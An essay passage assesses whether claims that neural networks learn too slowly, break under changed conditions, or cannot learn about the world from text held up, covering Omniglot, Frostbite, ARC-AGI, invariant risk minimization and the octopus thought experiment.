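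In their report, Lake and colleagues reviewed three years of work by other labs. Many had tried the matching task, but mostly in an easier form, with choices from different alphabets and extra training characters made by rotating the originals. One popular type of network had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier form and 13.7% on the original task. Another network, trained on rotated and distorted images, had an error rate of 1.5% on choices within one alphabet, which was better than people. But when Lake and colleagues cut the training to five alphabets, which is closer to what a person has seen, their own system's error rate stayed near 4% while the popular network's rose to about 30%. No lab had tried a new system on all five tasks.

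This is good evidence that knowing about pen strokes helps a learner that has few examples. It is weaker evidence about the limits of neural networks, because the networks saw only finished images, while Bayesian Program Learning also had recordings of the pen movements. Lake and colleagues acknowledged this difference and re-released the recordings in a more convenient format so that others could train networks on them.

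In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at Google's AI company DeepMind had raised another objection. They agreed that humanlike intelligence needs rich internal models, but they wanted machines to learn the models themselves. They pointed to a network that could draw plausible new examples of a character after seeing it once, and that also worked on faces without any change. Lake and colleagues had complained that the network needed extensive training beforehand. Botvinick and colleagues answered that an engineer who picks pen strokes as the building blocks relies on training as well, in the form of a lifetime of experience. They also doubted that anyone could write a comparable program for Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

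Other commentators took up both sides. Davis and Marcus titled their commentary *Causal generative models are just a start*. Hansen, Lampinen and two co-authors published theirs, *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, six years before Lampinen's experiment with the five-variable systems.

A current language model couldn't meet the strict version of the Omniglot challenge, whatever its score, because it has trained on much more than five alphabets and the characters have been public since 2015. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a better test of learning a new concept from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the original puzzles stayed below 20% until 2024, and the winner of the 2025 contest on the harder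 ARC-AGI-2 set solved 24%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) reported that an open language model, running on limited hardware with no internet access, scored 87% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest. Several copies of the model write and test programs that transform the grids. Bayesian Program Learning also represented a concept as a program, but people had supplied the building blocks for its programs.

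### A thousand hours of Frostbite

The second challenge was *Frostbite*, a 1983 Atari game. The player hops between moving ice floes, and each fresh floe adds a block to an igloo. The player must enter the finished igloo before time runs out, while avoiding birds, crabs and bears. A few random jumps earn points, but finishing a level takes planning.

In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned 49 Atari games from only the pixels and the score, reaching human level or better on 29 of them. *Frostbite* was one of its failures. After 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than a tenth as much as the professional gamer who set the human standard after about two hours. Two of the paper's authors then watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and tried the game themselves.

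| Player | Practice at *Frostbite* | Share of the professional's 4,335 points |
|---|---|---|
| Tomer Ullman | about 15 minutes | 180% |
| Joshua Tenenbaum | at most 20 minutes | 155% |
| DQN (2015) | 924 hours | under 10% |
| Improved DQN (2016) | 231 hours | 46% |
| Improved DQN (2016) | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 1.85 hours | 21% or 78% |
| EMERALD (2025) | 1.85 hours | 5% |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 1.85 hours | 17% |

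(The authors' figures come from one session each, and the test procedures varied somewhat between studies. Random play earns about 1.5%.)

Neural networks soon reached human scores. Improved versions of DQN had already reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score when Lake and colleagues wrote. *Agent57* (2020) passed the human benchmark on Atari games, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists an agent that scored about 541,000 points at *Frostbite*, about 125 times the professional's average. But these agents needed enormous amounts of play, so their scores don't refute the criticism that neural networks learn too slowly.

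The last three rows of the table come from a test designed to measure that speed by limiting play to 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours, per game. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), which introduces EMERALD, gives the low figure for DreamerV3, and *DyMoDreamer* (2025) gives the high one, so a single *Frostbite* score is not very reliable. Over all 26 games in the test, DyMoDreamer averages 157% of the human score, but its median is 71%. Games like *Boxing*, where it scores 94 to the human's 12, raise the average considerably.

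All three agents learn a world model of the game and use it to improve their play. They still didn't reliably match the professional's score within the two hours the professional had, so having a model is not enough to learn at human speed. Prior knowledge also matters. A reviewer of the 2016 paper had objected that the comparison was unfair because people start a new game with years of related experience, while DQN starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and called this "the secret to their success". They thought machines should also have to work out how to apply old knowledge to a new task.

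### Learning a game from the prompt

A language model can do this without changing its weights. The text it reads before each new move includes its earlier moves and their results, so it can guess the rules, test the guess and use what it finds. Lake and colleagues had described neural networks as learning by gradually adjusting connection strengths. Botvinick and colleagues replied that newer networks could also store information quickly by other means. The models in the following tests learned this way.

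Language models did badly at first when they had to learn new games. *Language and Experience* (2025) gave people and machines ten lives in each of ten new games. The median person solved nine games, and a program that builds an explicit theory of the rules solved all ten. Language models on their own never got past more than one level of any game, and a version of DQN solved no levels.

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a broader test. Its co-authors include Tenenbaum and Gershman, two of the 2016 paper's four authors. The team adapted 100 popular phone and computer games and gave players two minutes of game time in each. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score. Models did worst on games that depend on memory, planning or learning how the game world works. But these were action games, and the model chose its moves only once per second of play,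 so slow reactions may explain part of the gap.

Three months later, another study co-authored by Tenenbaum, *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), reported results much more favorable to the models. It compared 32 people with eight reasoning models on twelve simple games whose objects were colored squares. The models received general hints about games of this type but not the rules. Most of the models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while two kinds of reinforcement learning agent needed orders of magnitude more. People solved 75% of the levels and the best model solved 65%. A program with hand-written concepts of how such games work solved 64%, so its built-in knowledge gave it no advantage over the best model.

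The models still differed from people in one respect. After winning a level, a person usually wins it again in fewer steps, but some of the smaller models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had already described a shorter one in their reasoning. Botos and colleagues also found that the models' internal states predicted the players' brain activity about ten times better than those of the reinforcement learning agents. This is some evidence that the models learn as people do, but two systems can track the same things in a game and learn them in different ways.

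The sharpest test of learning speed is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The scoring, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counts every action a player takes the first time they play a level, including those spent learning the controls. The score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the machine's, squared. If people need 20 actions and a model needs 40, the model scores (20/40)² = 25%.

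*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. A model could score 7.78% by finishing every game with 3.6 times as many actions as people, but many models got stuck early. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the problem to the test software, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

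Models also had difficulty seeing the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the games as closely as possible in short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level in an average of 29 steps, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were nearly equal.

Then, in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% on games that are not public. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The higher score is the fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Other models followed. Frieder's system, whose weights never change in response to the test games, scored 76% on the public leaderboard of a related contest by testing guesses about the rules and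 writing down what it had confirmed.

Neural networks therefore no longer need hundreds of hours to learn what people learn in minutes, at least for turn-based puzzle games. People are still much more efficient if all prior experience counts, because a model has trained on far more text than anyone could read before it plays its first ARC-AGI-3 game. Lake and colleagues made a similar comparison for Go. AlphaGo had learned from 100 million games or more, while its opponent Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 in his life. But the 2016 paper treats prior knowledge as part of the solution to slow learning, so its complaint about how much practice networks needed at *Frostbite* has to be judged by practice at the new game.

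### Does the model have to be explicit?

ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. Astra wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. Lake and colleagues described people learning *Frostbite* in much the same way, picking up one rule after another and assembling them into a theory.

Zeng and colleagues' software requires a language model to write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude models working this way scored about 99% on the public games. This could mean that fast learning depends on an explicit causal model like these programs.

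*Tycho* (Lehmann, 2026) tested that idea by comparing several ways of using such programs. With Claude Opus 4.8, the best arrangement let the player decide when to ask a separate agent to build a model of the game, and scored 88.5%. Repairing the model automatically after every wrong prediction made it more accurate but lowered the score to 83.1%. A program can predict every screen correctly without showing what the game's goal is. With newer language models, every arrangement scored at least 98.7%, including one in which the player only reasoned about its next move. Players still needed somewhat fewer actions with explicit programs. The Claude models wrote these programs only when prompted, but learned the games without them.

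### How the claims fared

The performance claim held for networks trained from scratch on each task, which still need far more practice than people on many games. Training networks this way was the trend in 2016, and Lake and colleagues wrote that humanlike learning machines would have to "reach beyond current engineering trends". A broader reading of the paper, that neural networks in general would remain slow learners, was wrong by September 2026, except perhaps for fast action games. The poor results from *AI GameStore* on those games predate the jump on ARC-AGI-3 and may be out of date.

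The paper doesn't quite claim that the ingredients must be designed in, because its authors were agnostic about where they come from. They did suspect that training couldn't produce the ingredients from scratch. That suspicion has held up badly for new games, which Astra learned without being given the rules or a list of the objects. They deserve some credit for naming attention, which lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, as one of the most promising additions to neural networks. Today's language models depend on it. They were less accurate in expecting a better grasp of intuitive physics and psychology to help researchers build machines that understand language, because the machines that learned new games quickly had started with text.

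We don't yet know whether machines need causal models to learn as people do. Astra's written rules suggest that they do, and so does the fact that explicit programs let a learner take fewer actions. The Claude models show that a fast learner needn't write a causal model down, but they could still have one in their internal states. A good way to find out more would be to test learners on the 2016 paper's list of odd goals for someone who has just learned *Frostbite*, such as dying as quickly as possible or beating a friend by only a few points. A player who understands the game can switch to any of these at once, while one who has learned only which moves earn points would have to start again.

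## The claim that models without causal structure fail when conditions change

A player who understands *Frostbite* can switch goals while the rules stay the same. A harder test keeps the goal but changes the rules or the surroundings. Around 2019, several leading machine learning researchers argued that ordinary neural networks fail this test because they rely on correlations, which often stop holding when conditions change, whereas causal relationships mostly persist.

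*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the usual example, a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and most photographs of camels show deserts. The network can score well by calling green pictures cows and beige pictures camels, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. People call the animal a cow because of its shape, which is the same on sand as on grass.

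### Why causes should be more stable

Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, traced such failures to an assumption behind most of the field's successes: that the data a system meets in use come from the same source as its training data. Under that assumption, some methods provably approach the lowest possible error as the data grow. Interventions break the assumption. Schölkopf's example is a web shop that suggests a laptop to a customer looking for a laptop bag. Sales records link the two products equally strongly in both directions, but people buy the bag because they have the laptop, so this customer probably owns one already.

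Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made a similar argument. He told Wired in October 2019 that machine learning assumes a system will meet the same kind of data it trained on, which is often untrue in real life. In a paper that year, he and his colleagues predicted that a model with the right causal arrows would adapt fastest when a change affects only one mechanism, as many changes do. If the first hospital reversed its prescribing policy, for example, the drug would work as before, so the model would have to relearn only the prescribing part.

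*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) tested whether models with the correct causal direction adapt faster to change, using systems with one cause and one effect. The correct model adapted much faster after a change to the cause, but the reversed model sometimes adapted faster after a change to the effect.

In a 2021 review, *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that most work on causality starts from variables already chosen by a person, such as severity and recovery. A camera delivers only pixels, and one pixel doesn't cause another. They named the problem of finding high-level causal variables in raw data "causal representation learning". In a table comparing types of model, they marked purely statistical models as unable to predict after a change in conditions and causal models as able to. They put a question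 mark under whether causal models can be learned from data.

Pearl had put it more bluntly in January 2018, writing that a machine can't cope with changed surroundings unless it has a causal model of them, and that the problem "cannot be handled at the level of Association". But he expected people to supply the model, while Schölkopf and Bengio wanted networks to learn it through training methods designed for that purpose.

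Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example of the argument, with three quantities in a chain. They could be the rainfall upstream, the height of a river, and the reading on a river gauge:

- rainfall: X₁ = random noise with variance 10
- river: Y = X₁ + random noise with variance 10
- gauge: X₂ = Y + random noise with variance 1

The best prediction of the river from rainfall (X₁) and the gauge (X₂) is 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂, which relies almost entirely on the gauge. If the gauge sticks at one million, the prediction is about 909,000. A forecaster who uses only rainfall, the cause, is unaffected.

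However, forecasting only from causes protects against a broken gauge but is less accurate while the gauge works. During that time, the forecast from rainfall alone has an average squared error of 10, about eleven times the 0.91 of the forecast that uses the gauge.

### Invariant risk minimization

The best-known attempt to turn the argument into a training method was invariant risk minimization, the subject of Arjovsky and colleagues' paper. It works as follows:

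1. Keep the training data in separate sets, called environments, according to where or how people collected them. In one country, 80% of the cow pictures might show grass, and in another 90%.
2. Treat the network as two parts, one that turns a picture into features and one that turns the features into an answer.
3. Look for features that let the same second part be the best possible one in every environment.

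A green background is stronger evidence for a given animal in some countries than in others, so features that include the background fail the third step, while those that describe the animal's shape pass. Ordinary training shuffles all the pictures together, which destroys the information about what varies from place to place.

Checking the third step exactly is too slow for a neural network, so the practical version adds a penalty to the usual error. It chooses the network Φ that minimizes

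Σ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)², summing over the environments e.

R_e is the error in environment e, and w multiplies the network's output to adjust its confidence. If slightly raising or lowering w would reduce the error in any environment, the slope of the error with respect to w isn't zero there, and a penalty applies. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the size of the penalty.

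Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on classifying handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a digit's shape predicted its label only 75% of the time. They also colored each digit red or green. Color predicted the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test, they reversed the relationship, so the color rule that worked in training was right only 10% of the time.

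A network that relied on color would incur the penalty, because it would do better with more confidence in one training environment and less in the other. Shape is equally reliable in both environments, so a network that relied on it would avoid the penalty.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with colors reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
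| Ordinary training on gray pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The result is striking because nobody specified that color was the problem. But the researchers built the example to have exactly the structure that the method is designed to find. Their proof that the method finds stable features covers only linear models, whose features are weighted sums of the inputs. They could not extend it to nonlinear models such as neural networks.

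### Ordinary training catches up

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of invariant risk minimization, soon ran a much larger comparison. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), compared nine methods on seven collections of images, using 45,900 trained networks. They tested each network on a kind of picture left out of its training, such as cartoons or the photographs from one location. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and invariant risk minimization 66.0%. The best of the nine methods averaged 67.2%.

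Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed the strong results of ordinary training to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on altered copies of each picture). They randomly cropped, flipped and recolored all the pictures except the digits. People choose these alterations because they know that a mirrored or tinted cow is still a cow, so they are adding a little causal knowledge to the training data by hand.

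The comparison also exposed a practical problem, because someone has to choose the size of the penalty. On the colored digits, the two methods tied at about 52% when the researchers tuned them on data like the training data. When they tuned on data like the test data, invariant risk minimization won by 70.2% to 58.5%. (These are averages over tests on each of the three environments in turn, so they don't match the table above.) To tune the penalty the second way, users would need examples of the change they wanted the model to handle, and with enough of those they could simply train on them.

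Ordinary training still wasn't robust. The network correctly named only 47.2% of the wild animals that automatic cameras photographed at a location that was not in the training data. The researchers who warned about changed conditions had identified a real problem, but the remedies built to solve it didn't help.

In 2024, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested whether predictors that use only causes do better in new places at all. They tried 16 prediction tasks on tables of data about subjects such as health and employment. In every task, predictors that used all the available columns were more accurate than those that used only causes, including in places they had not trained on. This is probably because most changes between one state and the next are milder than the river gauge sticking at one million, so ignoring the other columns loses more accuracy than it protects.

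### More varied data

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained to match about 400 million pictures from the Internet with their captions. It had no causal graph and no penalty for unstable features. It did as well on ordinary photographs as a standard network trained on about 1.3 million labeled photographs, and much better on unusual pictures. On a set of sketches, CLIP named 60% of the objects correctly, while the standard network named 25%.

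Researchers disagreed about why CLIP did better than earlier models on images such as sketches. Alex Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that the gain came mainly from the variety of the training pictures, not from captions teaching more than one-word labels, as some had suggested. Another possible reason was that CLIP had already seen many sketches, because the Internet is full of them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by training similar models only on natural photographs, and found that a significant part of their usual performance on other styles depended on having seen examples of those styles.

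That is a good reason not to treat CLIP's score as proof that networks can cope with anything new. It matters less to someone who just wants the cows labeled. If the training pictures include cows on beaches, in barns and on trucks, the background no longer predicts the animal well, so ordinary training is less likely to rely on it. In the imaginary dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' 2019 paper, one character says that ordinary training can find stable features if a perfect predictor exists and the data come from many environments. Internet companies had data from many environments, although the remark sounded theoretical at the time.

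Medicine is harder because its data are scarcer and come from particular places. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite several systems that were trained on one hospital's data and did badly at others. John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. This helps a network predict pneumonia if the disease is much more common at one hospital in its training data than at another, but it doesn't help at new hospitals. The networks often did worse at hospitals outside their training data.

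Larger models still have this problem. In 2025, a Microsoft team found that leading models, including GPT-5, could often answer questions about medical images with the images removed, so they must have been using clues in the wording of the questions. The models that did worse on causal questions when placeholders replaced the names were also relying on clues that can disappear when conditions change.

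GPT-6 Astra mastered games it had never seen. An ordinary reader of the warnings from 2018 to 2021 would have expected a network without built-in causal structure to do badly at unfamiliar games.

The performance claim therefore held for networks trained on a narrow set of data, but not as a limit on neural networks in general. Networks trained this way often fail when a misleading pattern in their training data changes, even if they score highly on other data from the same source.

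### What an agent must know to survive every change

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, a system needs a causal model to cope with change. The experiments above could not establish whether such a model is necessary.

In their setup, an agent receives some information, makes one decision and gets a reward that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Someone then intervenes on the world's variables, including ones the agent can't see, and tells the agent what changed. If the agent makes the best possible decision after every such change, then for almost all environments, anyone who knows what it would decide in each case can work out the complete causal graph of everything that affects the reward, with all the probabilities. If the decisions are only nearly the best, the graph is approximate and may lack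 some of the weaker arrows. As long as the decisions fall only slightly short of the best, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The two matching coins from the discussion of Pearl's argument show how this works. The records are the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Suppose an agent has to guess Y without seeing either coin. It learns that someone will set X to 1 with probability p, and will otherwise set Y to 0.

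- If X causes Y, then Y will be 1 with probability p, so the agent should guess 1 once p is above one half.
- If Y causes X, then setting X does nothing to Y, which will be 1 with probability p/2. The agent should never prefer to guess 1.

An observer can tell which arrow the agent is relying on by varying p and noting where the guess changes. The observer can also use that point to calculate q, the probability that setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1. If q is more than one half, the agent should switch at p = 1/(2q), so a switch at 0.625 means that q is 0.8. Richens and Everitt's proof uses mixtures of interventions in the same way to recover the whole graph.

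The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains why the agent's knowledge must extend so far back. To keep its reward high, the agent has to know how the reward's immediate causes work. Someone may also interfere with whatever drives those causes, so the agent has to know about that too, and so on upstream.

The theorem also implies that an agent that learns only from records of the two coins can't be robust to every change, however large its network is. The causal hierarchy theorem limits which questions an agent can answer from observational data, and here the same limit applies to its decisions.

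Richens and Everitt's result assumes that the agent can handle a very large set of changes, covering every variable that matters. They expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, but less than the full graph. The result also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the world that determines the reward. That fits a doctor who sorts patients by risk, but it excludes chess, driving and most of what people mean by acting. (*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up paper that, judging by its title, extends the result to such cases.) Assuming that the agent knows what has changed doesn't weaken the result, because coping with an unannounced change is at least as hard.

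### From new conditions to new goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for agents whose actions do change the world. The agent pursues different goals in an environment whose rules stay fixed. It can see everything relevant and get from any situation to any other, and it must achieve goals that take several steps in a set order.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that can't both come true. Suppose an action works 70% of the time, and the agent must try it ten times after committing to either more than k successes or at most k. When k is six, a good agent chooses "more than six", which has a 65% chance. When k is seven, it switches to "at most seven", because "more than seven" has only a 38% chance. An observer can infer from this switch that the true rate is about 70%, even if the agent never states a probability.

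Suppose that the agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action really leads to some result with probability P, an observer can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points with goals of 101 steps and 0.75 points with goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have an accurate world model, even if it fails fairly often. An agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need one, and Richens and colleagues proved that its choices may contain no information about the probabilities.

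They also tried the method on a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the world's rules from the agent's choices with a low average error.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxed several of the conditions. The agent may choose partly at random, and it has to do well only on average over a set of test goals. When the agent can't see everything, the paper proves only that it must remember whatever it needs to predict the outcomes that the goals test. Nayebi also showed that, in general, even perfect performance on these goals guarantees only knowledge of interventions, not of counterfactuals, and that no such theorem can prove that an agent must notice a distinction its goals never test.

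The world model in the 2025 theorem contains less information than the causal model in the 2024 theorem. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows what each action leads to, even if it doesn't know which of two things it observes at the same moment causes the other. It needs that knowledge if someone interferes with one of them. Handling new conditions therefore takes strictly more causal knowledge than handling new goals, so an agent that succeeds with new goals may still fail when conditions change. For example, Astra's ability to learn unfamiliar games doesn't guarantee that it would notice that a hospital's records were misleading.

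### Needing a model without building one in

These theorems are the best support for the claim that capable systems need causal models. Earlier versions were nearly true by definition, because a defender could always say that a capable system must contain a causal model somewhere. Richens and Everitt set a measurable standard for capability and gave a procedure for extracting the causal model from a system that meets it.

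A skeptic can reply that the result is partly built into the premise. If an agent makes the right decision after every possible intervention, it is not very surprising that its decisions contain the facts about interventions. Richens and Everitt answer that each decision depends only on how the reward responds, yet the decisions together reveal the causal relations between hidden variables, which is surprising. Still, no person or machine does nearly as well as possible after every change, so the theorem describes a limit that real agents approach. Their conclusion depends mostly on the requirement of robustness, since they call causal world models "a necessary ingredient for robust and general AI".

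The theorems establish that the agent's behavior contains the information in a causal model. They don't require the model to look like a diagram or to be stored in one part of the network. The agent might not use the information to plan, and extracting it might take an impractical number of questions.

The same theorems weaken the design claim, because they apply however the agent was trained and whatever its architecture. An ordinary network that becomes robust enough has acquired the causal knowledge without anyone building it in. If a network doesn't become robust, the theorems don't show that a hand-built module would have helped. Richens and colleagues still argue that, since an agent can't avoid learning a world model, engineers may as well build systems that learn one explicitly, which they expect to need less data and be easier to inspect. That is a reasonable argument about efficiency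 and safety, but it implies that a network can also learn a world model without being designed to.

Recent evidence on whether built-in structure helps is mixed. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares networks that receive the correct causal graph with networks that don't. When both had the same training data and nothing relevant was hidden, the graph made no difference to their errors in unfamiliar conditions. It helped when part of the scene was hidden and when the layout changed. Engineers who already know the graph should probably use it in those cases, but Pearl made a much stronger claim when he wrote that robustness required a causal graph.

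## The claim that text cannot teach how the world works

More varied pictures helped networks recognize objects in unusual settings because they contained information that earlier pictures lacked. Some critics of language models argued that more text would not help in the same way, because text either leaves out what matters about the physical world or is useless to a model with no other experience of that world. If so, a language model would be unlikely to learn what happens when someone pushes, drops or breaks something.

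Unlike many critics, they gave examples that anyone could later try on a newer model.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, "form". They define meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. For example, a language model gets the words of a request to open the window, but not the window they refer to.

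In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, A and B are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. They expect the octopus to manage small talk. But when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it can only repeat what B used to say to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then an angry bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

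In December 2019, Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, OpenAI's best-known language model at the time. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt in which a man named Robinson asks a survivalist for advice. The first five continuations suggested that he:

- punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, and give the bear the sticks later
- go back to civilization and fetch his gun
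- place the sticks over his head, which would stop his heart
- "#YouCanDoIt" (a news report about a small grizzly followed)
- strap the sticks to his chest and run away

GPT-2 had evidently learned which words tend to appear near "bear" and "stick", but Bender and Koller concluded that it had not learned what any of those words meant.

They also gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals". Its answers were seven, six, ten and five, and one completion contained no number. They wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

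That sentence about three plus five was wrong before they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had published results for GPT-3, which had the same kind of training as GPT-2 but over 200 times as many weights as the version Bender and Koller tested. After seeing some worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in the test and 80% of the three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 wasn't just copying.

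Current chatbots also give usable advice about the bear, such as facing it, making noise and bracing the longest stick like a spear. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because the paper is famous and has been online since 2020. The chatbots' training data probably includes the example, along with many leaflets on bear safety. A better test would use a different animal and different equipment.

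Most of today's chatbots also fall outside the argument. Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, because a data set that pairs questions with answers provides more than form. Developers now train nearly every chatbot on feedback and tasks, and many also on pictures. The original GPT-3 is therefore one of the cleanest tests of their claim.

### What the octopus needs to know

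Bender and Koller are right that the octopus couldn't pick a coconut out from a row of objects, because it has never seen one. They infer from this that it can't help with the bear, but that doesn't follow, because A can see the sticks herself. She needs to be told that a long stick with a sharpened end will keep an animal at a distance. To tell her, the octopus would have to know how sticks, points and bears relate, which people write about all the time. The octopus in the story doesn't know this because A and B exchanged only trivial notes about their days. One that tapped the whole Internet would have read survival manuals and instructions for building catapults.

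Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and an octopus that hasn't learned meaning "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". Pearl and Mackenzie make nearly the same argument about lists of causal questions. Both arguments backfire, because a system that does answer new questions can't be using a list.

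In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues showed that a network trained only on sequences of symbols can learn about the world those symbols describe. They trained a small language model on written records of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3", not the board or the rules, yet almost all the moves the model predicted were legal. The researchers could work out the position of the discs from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves fit the altered board.

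The Othello experiment was an intervention on the network itself, so it is better evidence than a high score. But English records the world much less exactly than a list of moves records a game, and the network still had not learned physical facts such as the round shape of Othello discs.

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asking it to predict a program's output. They expect it to fail because the code doesn't show what happens when it runs. Colleagues had pointed out that shared code includes unit tests, which specify the output a programmer expects for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a model could conceivably learn from these, but only if its developers equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

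GPT-4 needed no such equipment. In early 2024, Alex Gu and colleagues reported that it correctly predicted the output of 81% of a set of short Python functions when it reasoned step by step. This doesn't refute the thought experiment as stated, because GPT-4 wasn't a pure language model. But, as with Pearl's argument, companies used richer data than the critics had assumed.

Defenders of the thesis can say that none of these results count against it. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, describes the catapult and bear scenarios as "illustrative, not diagnostic". On this reading, the thesis is about meaning, so a model could give excellent advice about bears without refuting it.

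Bender and Koller also made a forecast about performance, writing that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". This forecast can't be proved wrong, because its defenders can say that any test a model passes wasn't sensitive enough. Bender and Koller treat translation similarly. They write that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if a model that had seen only separate texts in two languages could translate as well as one trained on paired translations. They then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding.

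The claim about performance failed, most clearly on arithmetic. A narrower claim about data held up, which is that a system needs data other than text, such as captioned pictures, to connect the word "coconut" to the things that look like coconuts. People still disagree about whether a model that has learned only how words relate to each other knows what they mean. Test scores are unlikely to settle this, because people who agree on every score can still define "meaning" differently.

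### The object on the table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, argued that text leaves out some basic facts about the physical world. In January 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he gave an example on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*. Everyone knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this. He concluded that a machine trained on text, even "your GPT 5000", is "never going to learn about this".

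GPT-3's answers gave him good reason for doubt. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, a blog post from March 2022, quotes a researcher named Smith who asked GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. The answer was that there was nothing to worry about because "the spiral stairs curve outwards". Smith asked three more times and got three contradictory answers, one of which was "That depends. Do you have a TV?"

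But GPT-3 had already learned a fair amount about household objects from text. In PIQA, a test by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, the task is to choose which of two methods would work, such as squeezing a plastic bottle before or after holding it against an egg yolk to suck the yolk up. GPT-3 got 83% right in 2020, while people get about 95% and guessing gets 50%. GPT-3's developers found that some of the questions might have been in its training data, but it scored only about three points lower on the rest.

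LeCun's premise was also false. Introductory physics books contain many problems about a crate on the back of an accelerating truck, which is the same situation as an object on a table. To keep up with a table that accelerates at a rate a, an object of mass m needs a force of m·a. Only friction can supply it, and friction can't exceed μ·m·g, where μ measures how well the surfaces grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The object therefore moves with the table as long as

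a ≤ μ·g.

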